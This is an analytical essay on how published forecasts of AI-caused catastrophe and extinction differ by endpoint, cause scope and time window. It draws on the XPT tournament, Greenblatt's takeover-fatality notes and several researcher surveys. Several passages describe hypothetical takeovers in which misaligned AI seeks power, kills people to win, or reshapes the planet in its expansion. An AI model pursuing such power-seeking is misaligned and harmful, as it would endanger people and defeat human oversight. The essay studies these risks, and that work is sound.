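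The ratio between the two groups' estimates also depends on the endpoint. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but for catastrophe by 2100 it is less than six times. For events by 2030, the experts' median is 200 times as high for extinction and 35 times as high for catastrophe.

The superforecasters' extinction estimate was a much larger share of their catastrophe estimate for AI than for the other risks in the tournament. They put nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4% and nuclear extinction at 0.074%, a share of about 2%. The share was about 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural ones. They considered nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill almost everybody.

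These shares are ratios of medians, which can be far from the ratio that a typical forecaster has in mind. Take three people:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.8% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| C | 40% | 24% | 60% |
| Median | 10% | 1.8% | 60% |

The ratio of the medians is 1.8/10, or 18%, the same as the superforecasters' figure for 2100. But the median of the individual ratios is 60%, and no one in the group has a ratio close to 18%. The two differ because the ratio of the medians divides A's probability of extinction by B's probability of catastrophe. The ratio of the means, 51% here, is easier to interpret because it is an average of the individual ratios, weighted by each person's probability of catastrophe. The proper way to find a typical ratio is to divide each person's answers before taking the median.

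The XPT shares also depend on who is in the group. Among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the medians for 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a share of 5%. Their catastrophe median was slightly lower than that of superforecasters in general, but their extinction median was much lower. For the best fifth of experts the share was 8%, though that fifth had only five people.

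The smallest numbers are the least reliable. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 is one in a million, and Karger says researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their answers were about six orders of magnitude lower. One of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who had mostly considered the question before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could be larger than the difference between a share of 1% and one of 6%.

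AI progress since 2022 gives a further reason not to treat the shares as fixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. If the share of catastrophes that end in extinction depends on how capable AI is, forecasters who had foreseen this progress would probably have given higher shares for 2030 and 2050, as well as higher risks.

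### Killing the last few thousand people

The XPT teams gave many reasons why a catastrophe might stop short of extinction. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who don't depend on the rest of civilisation. Either group alone would keep humanity above the threshold for extinction of 5,000 people. Weapons that destroy cities or spread through crowds become less effective as survivors become fewer and more scattered, and a single isolated tribe could outlast even the worst engineered disease.

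Several teams doubted that an AI would bother to kill everyone, because tracking down every island and jungle village would take enormous resources and the inhabitants would be no threat to it. One team compared them to raccoons, which humans have never felt the need to exterminate. On this view, an AI would have to want extinction for its own sake, not just power or safety. Other forecasters pointed out that people would fight back, and that the major powers have forces all over the world, including under the sea.

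Some forecasters replied that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has yet imagined. Others described ways people could die without being targeted. An AI might lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or turn all available matter into computing hardware.

The argument about the Sahara is strong for disasters in which AI helps people fight wars, or in which an AI kills in order to win, because remoteness is a good defence against weapons. It is weak if the AI wins and then rebuilds the planet for its own purposes, because remoteness doesn't protect anyone from a change in the atmosphere.

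This disagreement continued in the 2023 project, where the Forecasting Research Institute lists the difficulty of killing all humans among the groups' main disagreements. The forecasts mentioned earlier for the death of 60% of humanity show how far the groups differed on this. Dividing each group's median for existential catastrophe by its median for 60% mortality gives about 62% for the concerned group (20/32) and 12% for the sceptics (0.12/1). These are again ratios of medians, from 11 people on each side, and the definition of existential catastrophe also includes a permanent economic collapse. But the sceptics seem to have expected even a huge disaster to leave survivors who recover.

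### How many people a takeover would kill

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is the most detailed attempt to estimate how many people would die in an AI takeover. He puts the chance of human extinction given a takeover at about 25% and expects about 50% of the people alive at the time to die. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but they are useful because he explains how he reached his numbers.

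The largest part comes from industrial expansion. AIs with total power and no reason to spare anyone would kill everybody as a by-product of their growth, for instance by boiling the oceans or dismantling the biosphere for materials. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so a very slight wish to keep humans alive could be enough. The AIs might have picked up such a wish in training, or other powerful beings, such as aliens they meet later, might offer them something in return for sparing people.

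Greenblatt's calculation for industrial expansion runs as follows:

- The chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive is about 85%.
- The chance that a slight motive isn't enough is about 20%. The AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay, they might be locked in a race with one another, or they might simply never get around to it.
- Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
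- There is a 30% chance that the motive is much stronger, and some chance that the AIs don't want rapid expansion. These raise the chance that people survive the expansion to about 75%.

That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. AIs might also actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction. Finally, AIs might kill to win or keep power. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

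Treating the three causes as independent gives

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%,

close to his rounded figure of 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. This reader argued that if developers could make an AI keep caring about people after it became superintelligent, they would probably have prevented the takeover too. With the reader's figure, the chance that people survive industrial expansion falls from about 75% to roughly 10%. If 15 in 25 of these disasters still ended in extinction, expansion alone would cause extinction more than half the time.

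Greenblatt also defines extinction slightly differently from the XPT. The XPT question counted living humans, whereas Greenblatt doesn't count people as dead if they have willingly become digital minds. If an AI has rewired people's brains without their consent, so that they are now very different people, he counts the original people as dead.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Another writer, responding to these notes in 2026, thought that outcomes in between were much less likely than Greenblatt supposed. This writer's overall forecast has two peaks:

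| What superintelligence does | Probability |
|---|---|
| Kills everyone, or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Kills between 1% and 99% of humanity | 8% |
| Kills less than 1% | 63% |

The main argument is that people would resist. If the oceans were about to boil, they would fight desperately and either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die and billions to survive, the AI would have to care enough about humans to leave survivors but not enough to avoid killing the rest. The writer adds that societies tend to absorb damage up to a point, then fail all at once. For example, hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army protects civilians until it is defeated.

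The writer also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts kills some passengers but not others. The writer acknowledges that the analogy is loose. A crash is over in seconds, whereas an AI that has killed enough people to take over can stop killing. Greenblatt allows for this case when he treats killing as a means of taking power.

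The writer concludes that about 89% of people would die in a takeover, against Greenblatt's 50%. One can reproduce the 89% by supposing that about half of humanity dies in the middle row:

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 33/37 ≈ 89%.

This leaves the entire bottom row out of the calculation, which amounts to assuming that every takeover kills at least 1% of people. If takeovers with few deaths made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share would be 33/47, or 70%. Much of the apparent disagreement with Greenblatt may therefore be about how often AIs take power without killing many people. His figures are also compatible with two peaks, since an average of 35% in the cases short of extinction could come from a mix of takeovers that kill most people and takeovers that kill very few.

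Yudkowsky and his fellow researcher Nate Soares go further, arguing in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a takeover by superintelligent AI is practically the same event as extinction. The ratio between the probabilities of the two endpoints would then be close to 1. Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if the AIs had no motive to keep people alive, but he finds it implausible that such a motive would almost certainly be missing or too weak, given how little it would have to achieve.

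If outcomes have two peaks, setting a question's threshold at the death of 10%, 60% or 99% of humanity makes little difference to the forecast, because nearly every disaster that passes the lowest threshold also passes the highest. In the two-peaked forecast above, the chance of nearly everyone dying is 29/37, or 78%, of the chance that more than 1% die. The XPT groups' shares of 18% and 25% suggest that they expected many more partial disasters.

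### A 300-year figure in a ten-year forecast

In 2026 somebody asked Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's at Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. He answered that AI takeover in that time was about 35% likely, and that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. It is tempting to finish the sum for him:

35% × 25% ≈ 9%.

Greenblatt's 9% is the chance that AIs take over by about 2036 and that the takeover causes human extinction, which could come as late as 2336. In a footnote, Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so the ten-year window applies only to the takeover.

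The ten-year figure for extinction through takeover has to be lower, and Greenblatt's breakdown gives some idea of how much. Most of his extinction risk comes from industrial expansion, for which he gives no timetable, and a takeover in the ninth year would leave only one year for that expansion to kill everyone. If the only extinctions within the ten years came from killing during the takeover, the figure would be about 35% × 4%, or 1.5%. If half of all the extinctions happened within the ten years, it would be about 4.5%. Multiplying 35% by the expected deaths of 50% has a similar problem, because Greenblatt doesn't say when those people would die.

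### The Oxford survey of 2008

An older survey fits the two-peaked view surprisingly well. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the best guesses of people at a conference in Oxford about disasters before 2100. These are some of the medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction as a share of 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
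| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |

The participants seem to have thought that a superintelligence able and willing to kill a billion people would kill the rest too. Their median estimate for a billion deaths was the same for natural pandemics, but their median for extinction was a hundred times lower.

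A billion people was about 15% of the world's population in 2008, so the Oxford question's threshold is close to the XPT's 10%. The causes differ more, because the Oxford question was about superintelligent AI, whereas the XPT's covered AI in general, including systems that might contribute to a large but limited war. Counting more of those wars would raise the figure for catastrophe much more than the figure for extinction. This could explain part of why the extinction figure is 100% of the catastrophe figure for the Oxford question but 18–25% for the XPT.

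The survey is weak evidence because it was informal and Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The two medians of 5% also don't show that each person gave the same answer twice. People who fill in a form quickly tend to choose round numbers, and someone deciding between 4% and 5% may well have written 5% both times.

### Why no single factor works

Suppose a forecaster's only estimate is a 5% probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and we want to infer her probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. We can divide her 5% by the share of such catastrophes that end in extinction, but the result depends on whose estimate of that share we use. The table uses the XPT, the Oxford survey and Metaculus, a forecasting website. Hadshar quotes Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 and 1.9% for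 one that kills more than 95%.

| Source of the share | Share | 5% for extinction becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 100% | 5% |
| Metaculus | 48% | 10% |
| XPT experts | 25% | 20% |
| XPT superforecasters | 18% | 28% |
| XPT experts best at predicting others | 8% | 63% |
| XPT superforecasters best at predicting others | 5% | 103% |

The last answer is impossible. Borrowing a share from people who disagree with the forecaster about the level of risk is likely to mislead. The superforecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave extinction less than 0.1%, so somebody who gives it 5% evidently pictures the future differently and has no reason to adopt their view of how disasters end. In both the XPT and the 2023 project, the more worried group also had the higher share.

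Converting in the other direction, from catastrophe to extinction, is safer because multiplying by a share between 0 and 100% always gives a possible answer that obeys the inclusion rule. The result can still be very uncertain. A 20% chance of takeover implies a 5% chance of extinction through takeover using Greenblatt's ratio, but nearly 20% using Yudkowsky and Soares's.

Only a forecaster's own ratio between two endpoints, for the same date and causes, is a reliable basis for converting her estimate. If she hasn't given one, it is defensible to give a range of converted figures, provided the range names the people whose ratios it uses. In the table's sources, extinction's share of AI catastrophes by 2100 ranges from about 5% to 100%, which is too wide to show much about what any particular person believes.

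## Which causes are counted

Two forecasters can choose the same endpoint and still count different catastrophes, because they disagree about when AI is the cause. Published estimates use at least five cause scopes, and three imaginary catastrophes show how they differ:

- People release a pathogen that they designed with the help of AI.
- AI speeds up technological change so much that a frightened government starts a world war.
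- Countries fight a nuclear war over an old quarrel that has nothing to do with AI, although a well-made AI would have prevented it.

| Cause scope | What has to be true | Pathogen | War over rapid change | Preventable nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI | AI systems gain power in ways nobody intended | No | No | No |
| Unintended behaviour | AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted | Depends on who deployed the AI | No | No |
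| Direct harm | AI systems do the damage, by accident or because somebody misuses them | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Necessary factor | The catastrophe would not have happened without AI | Yes, if nobody could have designed the pathogen without AI | Yes | No |
| Poor use of AI | Humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing, deploying or governing AI differently | Yes | Yes | Yes |

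Carlsmith's estimate covers only power-seeking AI. The term "unintended behaviour" is less clear because it depends on whose intentions matter. An AI that helps terrorists design a pathogen is doing what they intend, but not what the company that released it intends.

"Direct" harm is vague too. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's model went viral, technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts from the websites Manifold and Metaculus, asked whether that loss would count. Most of the questions explicitly excluded it, but two didn't. One of those two asked about an AI-related disaster that kills a million people or does $1 trillion of damage before 2070, though its writer presumably didn't mean to count a fall in share prices.

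Deciding whether AI was a necessary factor requires imagining the same world without it. Suppose misaligned AI kills everyone in 2060, and a pandemic would otherwise have killed everyone in 2070. AI directly caused the extinction, but it wasn't necessary in the long run because humanity would have died out anyway. Apart from odd cases like this, each scope in the table roughly includes the ones above it. By the inclusion rule, a consistent forecaster's probability should stay the same or rise down the table. Christiano's rises from 11% for mass death caused by a takeover to 20% when he adds other causes, such as more destructive wars.

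### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

Two surveys published at about the same time in 2021 show the opposite pattern. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports what people working on long-term AI risk said about unintended behaviour. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports what a similar group said about every AI-related cause in the table.

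| | Bensinger | Clarke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | May 2021 | August 2020 |
| Replies | 44 of about 117 | 75 of 135 |
| Outcome | The future's overall value is drastically less than it could have been | Existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines it |
| Causes | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | Any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently |
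| Mean | 40% | 23% |
| Median | 30% | 10% |

Neither question had a deadline. Clarke's team also asked about the next 50 years, for which the mean was 12% and the median 5%. One of the organisers posted these overall figures in a comment under Bensinger's results. The published write-up focuses on how a catastrophe would happen.

For that part, respondents assumed that an AI-related existential catastrophe had happened and gave the probability of each of several scenarios. Three involved misaligned AI:

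- a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to take over the world;
- many systems that learn in training to seek influence, then fail catastrophically;
- systems that pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, so that humanity gradually loses influence over the future.

Clarke and colleagues asked respondents for the probabilities of five named scenarios and of "other scenarios". Three of the named scenarios were kinds of misalignment. The remaining two were a war that developments in AI had made worse and deliberate misuse outside such a war. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, while nearly two thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The median respondent's combined probability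 for the three kinds of misalignment was 50%.

That total makes it possible to compare the surveys on roughly the same causes. If half of the 10% comes from misalignment, the figure to compare with Bensinger's 30% is about 5%. Multiplying two medians is a crude method, and Bensinger's question may also include some of the "other scenarios". Still, matching the causes widens the gap from a factor of three to about six, so something other than the causes counted must explain it.

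### Who answered, and how

The choice of respondents may be one reason the two surveys' results differ. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers tend to be very pessimistic about AI. Of the 27 people who told him where they worked, five were from MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. His five MIRI respondents gave a mean estimate of 80%.

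Removing those five would lower his overall mean only from 40% to 35%. Also removing the 17 people who named no employer, some of whom may have worked at MIRI, would lower it to 28%, not far above Clarke's 23%. But the median among the remaining people would still be 26%, compared with Clarke's 10%. MIRI staff could therefore explain much of the gap between the means, but not most of the gap between the medians.

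The two surveys also reached different sets of organisations. Both went to MIRI, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, but Bensinger added OpenAI and DeepMind, while Clarke's team added a larger number of policy groups and small institutes. Bensinger suspected that an online argument in which he defended high estimates had influenced some of his respondents' answers.

The answer scales may also have mattered. Bensinger let people type any probability, whereas Clarke's team offered 33 options starting at 0.0001%, with 14 below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look normal. Anyone who picked the middle option as a moderate answer would have chosen 20%.

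A third possible explanation is the wording. A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", even if the survey writers meant nearly the same thing. Clarke's team gave respondents Bostrom's definition, but the organiser who posted the results thought some might have skipped it and answered about extinction.

The comments on Bensinger's survey show how far one person's number can move when the reading of the cause changes:

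| Answer | On another reading | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 15% | Leaves out futures that disappoint only because nobody builds AI capable enough to make them better |
| 56% | 38% | Takes "what the people deploying them wanted" literally, although those people may want bad things |
| 96% | About 85% | Leaves out disasters whose deployers didn't care what happened |

Bensinger also asked the same people how likely the future was to be drastically worse because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. Some people answered the two questions very differently. One gave 20% to a lack of research and 90% to unintended behaviour, because they thought research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient. Another gave 10% to a lack of research and 5% to unintended behaviour. This person thought a massive research effort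 might also fix failures of international coordination, and so counted things like climate change and the preventable nuclear war in the table above as results of too little AI safety research.

The two surveys differ in respondents, scale and wording, so their results can't show how much each factor contributed to the difference between them. All three probably contributed. The difference isn't evidence that any respondent was inconsistent, because answers to both surveys are available for hardly anyone.

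### The same reversal in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' large surveys of AI researchers had a similar result, but differences between respondents are a much weaker explanation for it there. The 2022 round had 738 respondents and the 2023 round had 2,778, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or, in 2023, in one leading journal. AI Impacts randomly assigned some of the 2022 respondents, and nearly all of the 2023 ones, a version of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In one version, the cause was "future AI advances". In another, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which is narrower because it excludes people misusing AI that they can control. A version added in 2023 had the broad cause and a limit of 100 years.

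| Cause | Year | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

In both years, the narrower cause got a higher mean than the broader one and twice the median. Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, called the first of these results weird and noted that different people had answered the two versions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offers as explanations random noise and the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how well it fits a mental picture.

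The doubling of the median reflects a small difference in the answers. People like round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10% and few answer anything in between. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the share of people who gave at least 10% in 2023 was 47% for the broad cause and 51% for the narrow one. That difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

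Chance is a reasonable explanation for the difference between the 2022 means. There were so few respondents, and their answers varied so widely, that random assignment would produce a difference of 4.8 points or more about one time in twelve even if the wording had no effect. Chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 difference, which was smaller, at 3.2 points, but came from samples so much larger that it would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The difference was also in the same direction in both years.

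The remaining explanation is that respondents judged the part and the whole inconsistently. People often find a specific story more believable than the general outcome it leads to, and "human inability to control" AI suggests a story in a way that "future AI advances" does not. A researcher might answer 5% if asked the general version and 10% if asked the specific one, and she would not notice the contradiction because she saw only one of them. Some people may also have misread the specific version as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI, which would raise their answers without any inconsistency.

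Machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The survey is vague about this, but respondents gave higher estimates for the version of the question that came closest to naming a mechanism, so more specific wording wouldn't necessarily have made the results less alarming.

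The reversal also makes it hard to say what the researchers' median really is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cautiously infers that the typical researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similar from AI, counting all AI-related causes and with no deadline. If researchers were consistent, the 10% for inability to control AI would mean that their median for all AI-related causes was at least 10%. But their median answer to the broad question was 5%, so one of the two figures misrepresents what they would say after comparing the questions, and the surveys can't show which.

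The question format also affected the answers. In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, little more than half the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, even though "extremely bad" sounds like the broader category and respondents were assuming very advanced AI. Some researchers may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. People also probably give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100 points among several outcomes than when they consider it alone.

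Who is surveyed can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that used nearly the same question as AI Impacts' broad version. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5% and its median was between 40% and 60%, compared with 16.2% and 5% among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later. The slight difference in wording may also have contributed.

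AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, so the 2023 figures appear to be its latest on these questions.

### Why the risks from different causes don't add up

Adding separate estimates for each cause gives the wrong total when causes overlap or when one catastrophe prevents another. The method is tempting because it is often harder to think about many causes at once than about a few.

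Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a pandemic kills everyone in the 2030s, and that in half of those cases the pathogen could not have been designed without AI. If humanity survives the decade, she thinks misaligned AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone later. She expects nothing else to cause extinction.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction through a pandemic, AI not needed | 10% |
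| Extinction through a pandemic designed with AI | 10% |
| Extinction through misaligned AI | 80% × 30% = 24% |
| No extinction | 56% |

The total risk of extinction is 44%. Adding her original 20% and 30% gives 50%, which is too high because the 30% risk from misaligned AI applies only if a pandemic hasn't already caused extinction. Adding all risk involving a pandemic (20%) to all risk involving AI (34%) gives 54%, which is too high because it counts the AI-designed pandemic twice.

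Forestalling also means that the risk from one cause can change because the risk from another has. If somebody found a way to prevent all pandemics, this forecaster's probability of extinction through misaligned AI would rise from 24% to 30%, because more people would live long enough to face it. Her total would therefore fall by 14 points rather than 20. Something similar may explain a result in the survey by Clarke and colleagues, where 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the single hostile AI since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have come to expect a different catastrophe to happen first. If so, they may still find the original argument as convincing as before.

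Clarke's team tried to limit double counting by defining misuse to exclude wars that would not have happened without AI, and by leaving more sudden takeovers out of the scenario in which humans gradually lose influence. The team acknowledges that its scenarios still overlap. For example, a war could begin because a misaligned system deceived a government.

The Delphi study's categories overlap much more. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* explains that "dangerous capabilities" include weapons development and cyber-offence, and that the harm can come from malicious people, misaligned AI or accidents. The 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities must therefore include many of the same cases as the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and others that are also in the figure for misaligned AI. Adding the three figures would count some disasters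 two or three times.

Even a total without double counting doesn't show how much risk AI adds, because AI may also prevent catastrophes. The forecaster in the example gives 34% to extinctions that involve AI. Suppose she also thinks AI will help scientists make vaccines, and that without AI the chance of extinction through a pandemic would be 25%. Then AI raises the total chance of extinction by 19 points, from 25% to 44%. Someone deciding whether to build advanced AI needs the 19-point increase, while someone deciding how much to spend on making it safe may care more about the 34%.

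### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey, to estimate the chance that more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period, first from any cause and then from AI. Members gave both estimates under rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and under slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant.

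The institute divided each person's figure for AI by their figure for all causes, then took the median. Experts attributed about 67% of catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. The XPT medians allow only a rougher comparison. For 2100, the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% for AI and 9.05% for all causes, a ratio of 24%.

AI's share of the total risk can grow even if other dangers stay the same. With rapid progress, the experts' medians for this century were 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, which leaves 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the median for AI was 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, and the rest is again about 5%. Subtracting medians is unreliable, so these figures may not match any one expert's views, but they are consistent with rapid progress adding danger from AI and leaving other dangers about the same.

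Some panel members could hardly imagine a catastrophe without AI. They assigned AI a high share of the risk because they thought a nuclear war or pandemic in a world full of advanced AI would nearly always involve it in some way. Members who thought the other causes could be separated from AI assigned it a lower share.

The question's wording may have encouraged both views. The institute's summary describes the event as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others. The first phrase suggests direct harm, while the second could cover any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI, or even any in which AI played a part.

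Panel members could therefore agree about the future and still report very different shares. Two experts might both put the total risk at 15%, made up of 4% for misaligned AI, 3% for pathogens that people design with AI, 4% for wars that AI helps bring about, and 4% for disasters in which AI plays no role. If one counts only misaligned AI and the pathogens, AI's share is 7/15, or 47%, but if the other also counts the wars, it is 11/15, or 73%. These shares differ by about 27 percentage points, compared with 37 points between the panel's medians for slow and rapid progress.

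## Converting between calendar windows

A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070 has to give at least a 5% chance of the same catastrophe by 2100. How much higher the second figure should be depends on when she expects the danger to come, and published estimates seldom include that information.

### Cumulative probability and the hazard rate

The cumulative probability for a year is the chance that the catastrophe has happened by then. The hazard rate is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the cumulative probability after n years is

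1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

A hazard of 2% a year gives an 18.3% chance of catastrophe over ten years, not 20%, because each year's 2% applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet.

The simplest way to convert between windows is to assume that the hazard never changes. Suppose the probability is p₁ over t₁ years and we want p₂ over t₂ years. The chance of getting through the first window is 1 − p₁, which must equal (1 − h) multiplied by itself t₁ times. So 1 − h is (1 − p₁)^(1/t₁), and raising that to the power t₂ gives the chance of getting through the second window:

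p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(t₂/t₁).

Carlsmith's 5% runs from 2021 to 2070, which is 49 years. Extending it to 2100 makes 79 years, and

1 − 0.95^(79/49) ≈ 8%.

Both figures imply a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year. His 2022 update to 10% would become about 16% by 2100. For probabilities as small as 5%, multiplying by 79/49 gives almost the same 2100 figure as the constant-hazard calculation. This shortcut fails for large probabilities. Under a constant hazard, 50% by 2070 becomes 67% by 2100, while multiplication gives 81%.

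### Testing the rule on the XPT

We can test the rule by converting the XPT medians for 2030 and 2050 to 2100 and comparing the results with the stated 2100 medians. Hadshar notes that forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, so the three windows are roughly 8, 28 and 78 years long. "Catastrophe" again means the death of a tenth of humanity.

| Median forecast | 2100 figure predicted from 2030 | 2100 figure predicted from 2050 | Stated for 2100 |
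|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, AI extinction | 0.2% | 3.0% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.001% | 0.08% | 0.38% |
| Experts, AI catastrophe | 3.4% | 13% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear catastrophe | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, extinction from non-human causes | 0.0039% | 0.0039% | 0.0043% |

The rule works well for nuclear war and for natural events such as asteroid strikes, even when used to extend an 8-year forecast to 78 years. Nuclear weapons and asteroids already exist, and forecasters had no strong reason to think that either would be much more dangerous in 2080 than in 2025.

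For AI, the 2030 figures are nearly useless for predicting extinction risk by 2100. Applying the rule to them gives a result that is too low by a factor of 15 for the experts and almost 400 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' 2030 figure of one in a million is very uncertain, but even if their true figure were a hundred times higher, the rule would predict only about 0.1% by 2100, which is still too low.

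Starting from 2050 looks much better, with three of the four AI predictions close to the stated figures. But this is less impressive than it seems, as the average hazard rates between the dates show:

| Average hazard per year | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, AI extinction | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
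| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear catastrophe | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |

The experts' hazard for extinction rises about twentyfold after 2030, then falls by more than a quarter after 2050. The very low hazard before 2030 and the higher hazard from 2030 to 2050 happen to average 0.039% a year, the same as the rate for 2050 to 2100. So the prediction of 3.0% is right by luck, and a different middle date would have made it wrong.

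The superforecasters' hazard for AI extinction keeps rising, and after 2050 it is almost five times what it was in the previous two decades. Their hazard for AI catastrophe doesn't rise in this way. They seem to have expected AI disasters to come at a fairly steady rate from 2030 onwards, but to become more likely to kill everyone. Forecasts from the same group can therefore need a different conversion for each endpoint.

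These rates are implied by medians, and individual forecasters may have had quite different patterns in mind. But the constant-hazard formula keeps forecasters' estimates in the same order, so if every member of a group had assumed a constant hazard, the group's medians would have followed the formula too. They didn't, so at least some of the forecasters expected the hazard to change.

### A hazard that peaks

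AI differs from asteroids because the most dangerous systems have to be built first. No AI of 2022 could have killed everyone, so the hazard then was close to zero. It rises as systems become capable of taking over or of helping someone design a terrible weapon. It might fall later if developers learn to control such systems or defences catch up. It might also stay high if each new generation of AI has to be made safe from scratch or if more people become able to misuse it.

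Three forecasters who all gave 10% in 2026 to a catastrophe by 2100 could hold these views:

| When the danger comes | By 2036 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard throughout | 1.4% | 6% | 10% |
| All of it spread over 2028 to 2038 | 8% | 10% | 10% |
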